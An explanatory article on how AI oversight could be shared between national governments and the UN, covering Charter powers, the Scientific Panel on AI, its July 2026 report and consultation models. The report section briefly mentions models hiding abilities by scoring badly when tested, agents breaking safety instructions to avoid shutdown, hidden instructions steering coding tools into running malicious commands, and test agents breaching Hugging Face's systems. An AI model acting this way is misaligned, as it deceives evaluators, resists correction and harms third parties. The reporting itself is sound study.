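# How national governments and the United Nations could share the oversight of AI

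## How authority over AI is divided between governments and the United Nations

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do, how companies build and use them and what harm they cause, and holding companies and governments to existing rules. National governments, and in Europe the European Union, do nearly all the oversight that has legal force. Since 2023, the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, has built up a smaller role studying AI and bringing governments together to discuss it. Officials and researchers have proposed that international bodies take on more work, such as testing models and inspecting data centres. How much they could take on depends on what national governments and international bodies are each legally allowed and practically able to do.

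Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer produces such a model in a training run, a long computation on large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power used in that run, counted in arithmetic operations. Monitoring means collecting information about AI systems, their developers and their effects, whether or not anyone is enforcing a rule. Verification is the narrower task of checking, with independent evidence, whether a state or company is keeping a commitment.

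### Why oversight begins with the state

A government has legal power over the companies and data centres on its territory and the products sold in its markets. It can pass laws, demand documents, send inspectors, impose fines and go to court if a company refuses to pay. No UN body can do any of this to an AI company unless a state agrees. The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, sets this limit. Under Article 2, all members are equal sovereigns, and the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement action by the Security Council.

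National rules on AI already differ a good deal. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, lists Chinese regulations on generative AI and on labelling its output, an American framework that helps organisations manage AI risks, and model governance frameworks from Singapore. Some governments also run national AI institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

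A country without AI developers or large data centres has the legal authority to control how people sell and use AI at home, but it can do very little about a training run on another continent. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, noted that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. The figure is a rough proxy, because most of those clusters lack the graphics processors that AI training needs. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, said that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them.

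Even the host governments cannot oversee every aspect of AI alone. A developer trains a model in one country and people use it in most others, but national regulations, as the Advisory Body put it, "end at physical borders". This makes it harder for a government to deal with harm from a foreign system, or to oversee the supply of chips, data and energy, which crosses several borders before a model exists.

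Incidents can spread in the same way. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and a fault in a widely used model may turn up wherever the model runs. The World Internet Conference counted about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, using data from a monitor maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and heavier press coverage. However, in the same report, only 322 (about 3 per cent) of the 11,079 cyberattacks that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024 affected more than one member state. The comparison is loose, because these were cyberattacks of every kind and an attack on one country may well come from another, but it suggests that national authorities could handle most incidents without an international response.

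Competition between states can also weaken regulation. Suppose one country requires six months of safety tests before a model goes on sale and its neighbour requires none. Developers in the stricter country lose half a year of revenue, and some may move, while a dangerous model from the neighbour can still reach the stricter country's citizens. Each government then has a reason to loosen its rules, even if all of them would prefer that everyone were strict. The Advisory Body warned of such a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. It is hard to say how strong the effect is in AI. A government with a large market can reduce the effect by making the tests a condition of sale for both foreign and domestic developers, but if a small country does this, developers may choose not to sell there.

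### Multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance

Governments that want to act jointly must choose who takes part. In multilateral governance, governments decide together, usually with one vote per state. Multi-stakeholder governance also includes companies, civil society, researchers and technical bodies, which may or may not have a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, shows the difference because it contains both forms. The decision was multilateral, since only states sit in the Assembly. According to its record, they adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025. Companies and campaign groups could give their views beforehand but had no part in the adoption. Among other things, the resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which companies,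 researchers and campaigners join ministers in the plenary. The procedure for reaching agreement is multilateral again, as the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold "intergovernmental consultations" on priorities, with everyone else's contributions serving as input.

The choice between giving each state one vote and holding open meetings affects who has influence. One vote per state protects small countries but leaves out the companies that own the models and know most about them. Open meetings include those companies but favour whoever can afford to attend, which is presumably why the Assembly asked donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Governments have not firmly chosen either approach. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy, they wrote that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature".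 For AI, they asked for both a multi-stakeholder approach and "full and equal representation of all countries".

### What each part of the UN can legally do

The General Assembly is the only UN organ in which every member has a seat. Under the Charter it may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations to states. It needs a two-thirds majority for important matters such as peace and security or the budget, and a simple majority for the rest. The United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains that in practice governments negotiate informally until nobody objects, and most resolutions pass without a vote. The Assembly's firm powers are internal. It approves the UN budget, sets each member's share and creates subsidiary bodies. So it can create an expert panel on AI and decide how to pay for it, but it cannot order a state to open a data centre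 to inspectors.

The Security Council is the UN body that can issue binding orders to states. It has fifteen members, and all UN members have agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Before imposing measures under Chapter VII, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then tell states to cut economic relations or communications with a country, and as a last resort it may authorise force. In principle, it could ban chip sales to a state that was building dangerous AI. Most of what the Council adopts does not go this far, and according to an entry on *Soft law* in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, only its Chapter VII resolutions are mandatory.

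The obstacle to action by the UN Security Council is the veto. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can still vote on sanctions, which means a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, could each block any measure against themselves.

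The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer and has no power to make rules. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten international peace to the Security Council, and the General Assembly and Security Council can assign the post further tasks. Secretaries-General have influenced AI mostly by convening experts and making proposals. António Guterres is stepping down after a decade in the post (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), and his successor will inherit any work he leaves unfinished.

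Specialised agencies stand further off. Each has its own founding treaty, its own member states and only the powers which that treaty gives it. The Assembly can coordinate their work through recommendations but cannot command them. Two of them matter most for AI:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards and runs the annual AI for Good summit. It shares the field with other standards bodies. By the Advisory Body's count the ITU and its main counterparts had between them published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, twice as many as in 2022, with no agreed meaning for words as basic as "fairness" and "safety".
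- The UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) produced the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, which Hickok and colleagues describe as the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. UNESCO has since added a method by which governments can assess how ready they are to apply it.

Neither the ITU nor UNESCO can fine a company or withdraw a model from sale.

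States normally need a treaty to create a binding rule. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state becomes bound only when it consents, by signature, ratification or another agreed means. It must then carry out the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A General Assembly resolution needs no ratification and addresses all 193 UN members at once, but it generally creates no legal duty. Over time, a firmly worded resolution can serve as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. The Peace Palace Library advises researchers that aspirational wording is weaker evidence.

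Treaties also have drawbacks. A state can stay out, or enter a reservation that excludes particular clauses unless the treaty forbids it. Ratification can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it came into force in January 1980. A common compromise is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols. Because these treaties bind states, a duty on an AI company usually takes effect only when a national parliament writes it into law. Even a strong international regime would therefore depend on national regulators.

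### Subsidiarity and the functions that governments could share

Subsidiarity is the principle usually proposed for deciding which jobs should leave the national level. It holds that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied it to AI in an interview with Stokel-Walker. She argued that national governments should provide any measure they can, as should regional bodies and even industry self-regulation where it works. She said the UN should concentrate on problems that cross those boundaries. Her example was the detection and sharing of AI incidents, since a common system would spare every country from building its own.

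The principle is easier to accept than to apply, because it depends on what "able" means. The British government is able to test a frontier model, but most governments are not, and leaving a job to them may mean that nobody does it. In a race to the bottom, each state is able to regulate but unwilling to go first. Applying the principle to oversight as a whole gives no useful answer, so it has to be applied to each function separately. Eight functions cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed to share.

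| Function | The work | Where a state acting alone falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Summarising the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause | States duplicate one another's effort and may distrust a rival's conclusions |
| Consulting | Hearing governments, companies and others before anyone sets rules | Foreigners who live with the results have no voice |
| Testing | Measuring a model's dangerous abilities by experiment | Few states have the staff or the access, and methods differ |
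| Reporting | Telling other authorities about incidents | The same fault may appear abroad before word gets there |
| Inspecting | Visiting data centres and checking records of training runs | Rivals will not take a state's word about its own sites |
| Auditing | Checking whether a national regulator does its job | A regulator cannot credibly audit itself |
| Enforcing | Imposing a cost on whoever breaks a rule | Foreign states, and firms with no assets in the country, are out of reach |
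| Funding | Paying for expertise, compute and access to AI | The countries that need most have least to spend |

These functions require very different commitments from governments. Assessing, consulting and most funding need only a resolution and some money, because no state has to submit to outside authority. Testing and reporting can run on voluntary cooperation between national bodies. Inspection requires more, because someone has to give the inspectors access. Proposals for it often borrow from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which states agree to declarations, material accounting and inspections. Auditing could take the form of jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a country's AI regulation and leaves individual firms and models to that country's regulator.

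The Advisory Body drew up a similar scale, ranking functions by institutional "hardness" from scientific horizon-scanning up to compliance and accountability. Respondents to its consultation said that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for assigning such functions to an institution. The need for treaty obligations follows fairly directly from the UN Charter. The judgement that nobody had made the case dates from 2024 and depended on how dangerous AI looked at the time.

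### How the UN came to work on AI

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Their consultations drew more than 250 written submissions, and they published their final report on 19 September 2024. The members described the report as a majority consensus that did not require any of them to endorse every point.

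The UN's Advisory Body concluded that too few countries took part in AI governance, although plenty of documents on it already existed. It looked at seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and counted which countries had joined each. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54. The Advisory Body also found that the initiatives were poorly coordinated and that commitments were seldom put into practice. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with no single body in charge, a regime complex. The Advisory Body proposed working with this regime complex rather than replacing it, and made seven recommendations. Three days after it published them, governments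 adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. They took up some of the recommendations much more fully than others.

| What the Advisory Body recommended | What governments put in the Compact |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | A commitment to create one |
| A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | A commitment to start one, with no frequency given |
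| An AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards | A call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| A capacity development network of training centres | Encouragement for partnerships on training and on access to models, data and compute |
| A global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options |
| A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
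| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office to coordinate digital work across the UN |

Governments thus committed to the two items that involved study and discussion, and softened those that required money or common rules. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that the Compact's wording grew vaguer with each revision as negotiators sought consensus.

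The Advisory Body considered an international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement but did not recommend one, citing states' lack of appetite for "an expensive new organization". It named developments that might change its answer, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state. It also conceded that waiting for the threat to appear might make a response too late, which is hard to reconcile with its recommendation to wait. To address this, its members proposed that scientists keep watch in the meantime.

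Eleven months later, Resolution 79/325 fulfilled the Compact's two commitments by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts write an annual report, and the Global Dialogue. The terms are modest because the Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive" and both bodies must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The Advisory Body had wanted the dialogue to let states volunteer information about serious AI incidents, but the UN General Assembly left incidents off the list of topics.

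It also confined both bodies to the non-military domain, as the Compact had done. Separate resolutions address military AI, and a separate group of government experts works on autonomous weapons. This division suits governments that do not want armed forces on the agenda, but it fits the technology badly. The Advisory Body had observed that civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart in aviation and shipping but not in general-purpose AI, where the same model may serve both.

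The Assembly can revisit the two mandates at a high-level review of the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the mandates as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that this review is the only point at which states could give the Panel and the Dialogue "more teeth". Member states can still propose a new resolution on AI to the Assembly at any time.

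## Scientific assessment of AI for all governments

Governments have handed assessment to the UN more fully than any other oversight function. The experts on a scientific assessment body read the published research on a subject, judge how strong it is and summarise it for officials, but do no experiments. Governments without AI specialists then have an alternative to companies' accounts of their own products, and governments that distrust each other have a text that none of them wrote.

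The usual model for this kind of assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has used much the same design to assess nature since 2012. Governments take a large part in the work of both, but they have almost no part in the work of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI once they have appointed its members.

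### How the climate and biodiversity panels write a report

An IPCC report goes through four stages:

1. Scientists and officials draft an outline of the questions, and the plenary, where every member government has a seat, approves it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses the authors from among them.
3. The authors write a first draft for outside experts to review, then a second for both experts and governments. They have to answer every comment.
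4. Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, until nobody objects. They accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without editing it.

One IPCC assessment takes hundreds of people (Geden 2025). The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 review comments that needed answers. IPBES works in a similar way. Its member governments choose the topics and approve the summaries, while a panel of experts selects the authors, mostly from government nominees.

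In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that a cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES. He says governments will use a report only if it reflects their own concerns, but scientists lose their credibility if governments can dictate the findings. Both bodies balance these needs through the four stages, which let governments decide the questions and the final wording of the summary but leave the evidence to the authors.

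### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

Government approval makes findings harder to disown, because a minister who disputes one at climate talks has to explain why their own delegation agreed to it. Authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support, so delegates can remove true statements more easily than they can insert false ones.

Governments can approve a scientific assessment and still decline to endorse it later. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report.

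Requiring governments to approve the summary causes delays and omissions, because a single government can hold up a sentence. After the approval session of April 2014, the economist Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. Any passage that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed. The evidence remained in the full report, but few ministers read it. Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

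The delay would probably do more harm in AI than in climate science. An estimate of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles is still useful after seven years, but a description of the best AI models is out of date within months. Government approval would also let the few countries that host frontier developers delete sentences about their own companies.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an Advisory Council could amend the text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority, so that no single objector could block it. In the UN negotiations, according to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the final design is much closer to their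 position.

### How the UN appointed its Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly set conditions for the Panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest at nomination and afterwards.

The UN accepted applications to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then put a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly.

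The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 members had no recorded position. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank.

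The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and most are academics. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

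The Scientific Panel's members produce an annual report synthesising existing research, and may issue shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The co-chairs present the report to the Global Dialogue, and can brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. No government edits the report, and the panel's FAQ rules out any UN review or approval of the findings. Governments influence the panel through appointments and the power to renew or change its mandate.

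### The International AI Safety Report

When the Panel began work, another international assessment of AI already existed, the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023. According to a UK government notice, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025. The second full version followed in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel.

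The Safety Report covers only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The Scientific Panel also covers AI's benefits, its effects on work, culture and children, and systems built for a single task, such as reading medical scans. Their sponsorship differs too. Governments outside the 29 had no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, while every UN member could vote on who would sit on the Scientific Panel.

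| | IPCC | IPBES | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments in plenary | Governments in plenary | The members, within the Assembly's mandate | The chair and writers, within the scope agreed after Bletchley |
| Who picks the authors | A bureau of scientists, from nominations | A panel of experts, mostly from government nominations | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Britain commissioned the chair, who leads the writers |
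| Who comments on drafts | Outside experts and governments | Outside experts and governments | No fixed procedure; members may consult outsiders informally | An advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries and three organisations |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The members, by "broad consensus" | The chair and writers |
| Time per cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year | About one year |

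The two AI assessments overlap, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel's first report cites the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the difficulty of governing before enough evidence is available.

### What the Panel found in July 2026

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran through May.

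Much of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) report is about how fast AI is progressing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also cited research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

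Methods for testing AI have not kept up with the technology. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose what to show governments. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and the Panel warned that such a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring badly. The Panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey their instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

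AI's ability to find security flaws can help both defenders and attackers. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser made 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with such a model could look for the same flaws. AI agents are also targets. Attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding tools read, and got widely used tools to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

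The Panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Companies made 91 per cent of these models. Computing power is even more concentrated than model development.

The benefits the Panel found depend heavily on how people use AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because clinics were ready to treat them. In Türkiye, a randomised experiment tested AI with nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave only guided hints did 127 per cent better. The students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, which suggests that they had used it in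 place of their own thinking. The tutor's hints reduced this effect.

Many of the harms fall on people far from where companies build AI. Models work well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The Panel also cited an estimate that people had made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South.

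The members could not reach a firm conclusion on other questions. Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen employment fall by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel could not say how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It listed more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on whether they work.

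The members concluded from this that governments face what they called an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

The members wrote the text in haste and made some errors. In the summary they compare the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but in the economics chapter they use 1940 for what is evidently the same finding. They also describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". These errors do not undermine the main findings, but an outside review like the IPCC's would probably have caught them.

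The Panel does not need governments to approve its report, but the need for agreement among its members still pushes it towards caution. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and she called the result the floor of their concern rather than the ceiling. The IPCC indicates how sure it is of its findings, using "likely", for example, for a probability of at least 66 per cent. Readers of the Panel's report often cannot tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or disagreement among the members.

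### The refusal to make recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He said that recommending policies would politicise the members' work and so damage their ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

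The panel showed less restraint than its co-chairs suggested. In the report, its members wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and said that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help poorer countries. Each point may well be right, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice that a UN panel has spoken well of two UN projects.

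The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, dealt with loss of control, which the Panel defines as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief examined a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), all three were present in the breach.

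The members concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control AI agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which comes close to telling governments who is responsible for it.

The Panel can publish without government approval, which let it release the brief only months after the incident and in time for the Assembly's yearly gathering of world leaders. A body that needed approval could hardly have done so. But the brief also had less checking: the Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had noted before it appeared that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

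### Members from technology companies

Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The Russian member whom Ukraine objected to is a managing director at Sberbank, in charge of human-centric AI. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The Assembly's limit of two members per employer stops any one company from dominating, but it does not cap the industry's total share.

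The UN replies that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. As UN experts on mission, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source", which would include an employer. There is also a practical case for including company employees, who know things about AI that academics do not. But the members' disclosures are not public, so outsiders have to trust that someone has dealt with the conflicts of interest.

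Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, compared the Panel's handling of members' interests with practice at three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every declaration and to set rules for when a member must step aside.

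Tucker and colleagues raise the same point about money. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) went further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleging close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Publishing the amounts and the declarations would let readers judge such claims and would take the Panel very little effort.

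The critics also have connections. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beneath the article, and the critics are asking the Panel to meet roughly the same standard of disclosure.

### Missing rules of procedure

The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of governments that sets rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The General Assembly gave the Scientific Panel no such rules because, in Oweke's account, governments could not agree on them and settled for a vague resolution. This leaves the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both write and apply the rules. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they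 agreed.

The July report gives a short account of meetings but contains no such procedure. It states that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", but does not specify how many members must agree before a finding is included, or what happens to a minority view. The Panel's stated purpose includes documenting scientific disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues objected that the members had smoothed it over. Without a stated rule for agreeing on findings, the worry about company employees is also harder to settle, because four members out of 40 have little weight under majority voting but a great deal if each of them can block a sentence.

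The members had only four months, and they called the report preliminary. That excuse will be much weaker for the next annual report, due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

The secretariat's position is also unclear. Oweke writes that governments did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other bodies. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling", and staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. Tucker and colleagues still want a firmer separation because the office has its own policy agenda.

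### The definition of AI

The Panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording hides the people who build them. He traces the change from 2019, when the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and of systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in its 2023 revision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 brought back the word "designed", but the Panel left it out, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that if officials think of AI as something that acts by itself, they will forget to ask who made it act that way.

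He is right about the wording, but its effect is probably small. As he acknowledges, the members wrote elsewhere in the report that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". They also criticised developers for setting their own risk thresholds, and Bengio said at the launch that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". The definition also has no legal force. A law can define AI in neutral terms and still place duties on the company that sells it, as the EU's does. The risk is that a government drafting its first AI law copies the definition without the rest of the report. Adding a clause about who designs these systems would prevent that.

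### Reliance on what companies publish

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of inconsistency. Its members warned that developers assess their own models, but then relied on evidence from developers or people close to them without explaining how they had corrected for possible bias.

The report takes some of its evidence from an AI developer and some from outside sources. Its account of AI's hacking abilities draws on Anthropic's descriptions of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected partners. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser but not the model. The data on capability trends come from Stanford University and from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations independent of the AI companies. The figures on market concentration come largely from the OECD and academic researchers.

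The Panel could label its sources more clearly, for example by marking each figure that only a developer has measured. It cannot check those figures itself, because the General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research and gave it no right to examine models. If only the developer has tested a system, the Panel can report the developer's result or leave the system out. Better evidence would have to come from organisations with the staff and access to run their own tests.

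## Consultation among governments, companies and civil society

Scientists can tell governments what AI does, but not whose interests should come first when safety, cost and access to the technology conflict. Before making that choice, governments can consult people with a stake in it, such as companies, trade unions, academics, technical bodies and civil society (campaign groups and charities). International organisations differ widely in what they let such outsiders do.

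### From a written comment to a vote

Governments can publish a written submission and then ignore it. The right to speak is worth somewhat more, because a minister who hears an objection in front of a full hall may feel obliged to answer it. The UN Charter lets the Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations, and more than 6,000 now have consultative status. Those in the top category can speak, propose agenda items and submit statements of up to 2,000 words. Governments control which organisations are admitted, and nineteen of them sit on the committee that examines applications. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years for approval.

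Setting the agenda often gives more influence than speaking, because whoever chooses the topics can keep out an awkward question. A vote gives even more influence, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) is almost the only intergovernmental body that lets non-government representatives vote.

Each ILO member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. They vote separately, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. A convention, the ILO's form of treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. Every government must then put the convention before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, even if it does not intend to ratify it. The ILO has adopted more than 190 conventions since 1919, and by 2020 all its members had ratified the one on the worst forms of child labour.

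The ILO's history also shows how an industry with a vote can obstruct oversight. Every year a committee of governments, employers and workers chooses which countries to question about broken commitments. In 2012 the employers disputed whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike, and the committee failed to agree on a list of countries. AI developers with a similar role could delay scrutiny of their own conduct.

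The ILO's design would also be hard to copy for AI. Most countries have employers' federations and trade unions whose members choose their leaders. But nobody elects AI campaign groups, and most countries have no frontier AI developer to send as a delegate.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is open to almost anyone but makes no decisions. Governments agreed to create it in 2005, at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, after failing to settle who should control the internet's address system. The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory group from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community to plan the programme. The forum has met every year since 2006, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025. Critics say that it changes little, while defenders say that people speak more frankly when they are not negotiating a text and that other bodies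 take up ideas from the forum, an influence that is plausible but too diffuse to measure.

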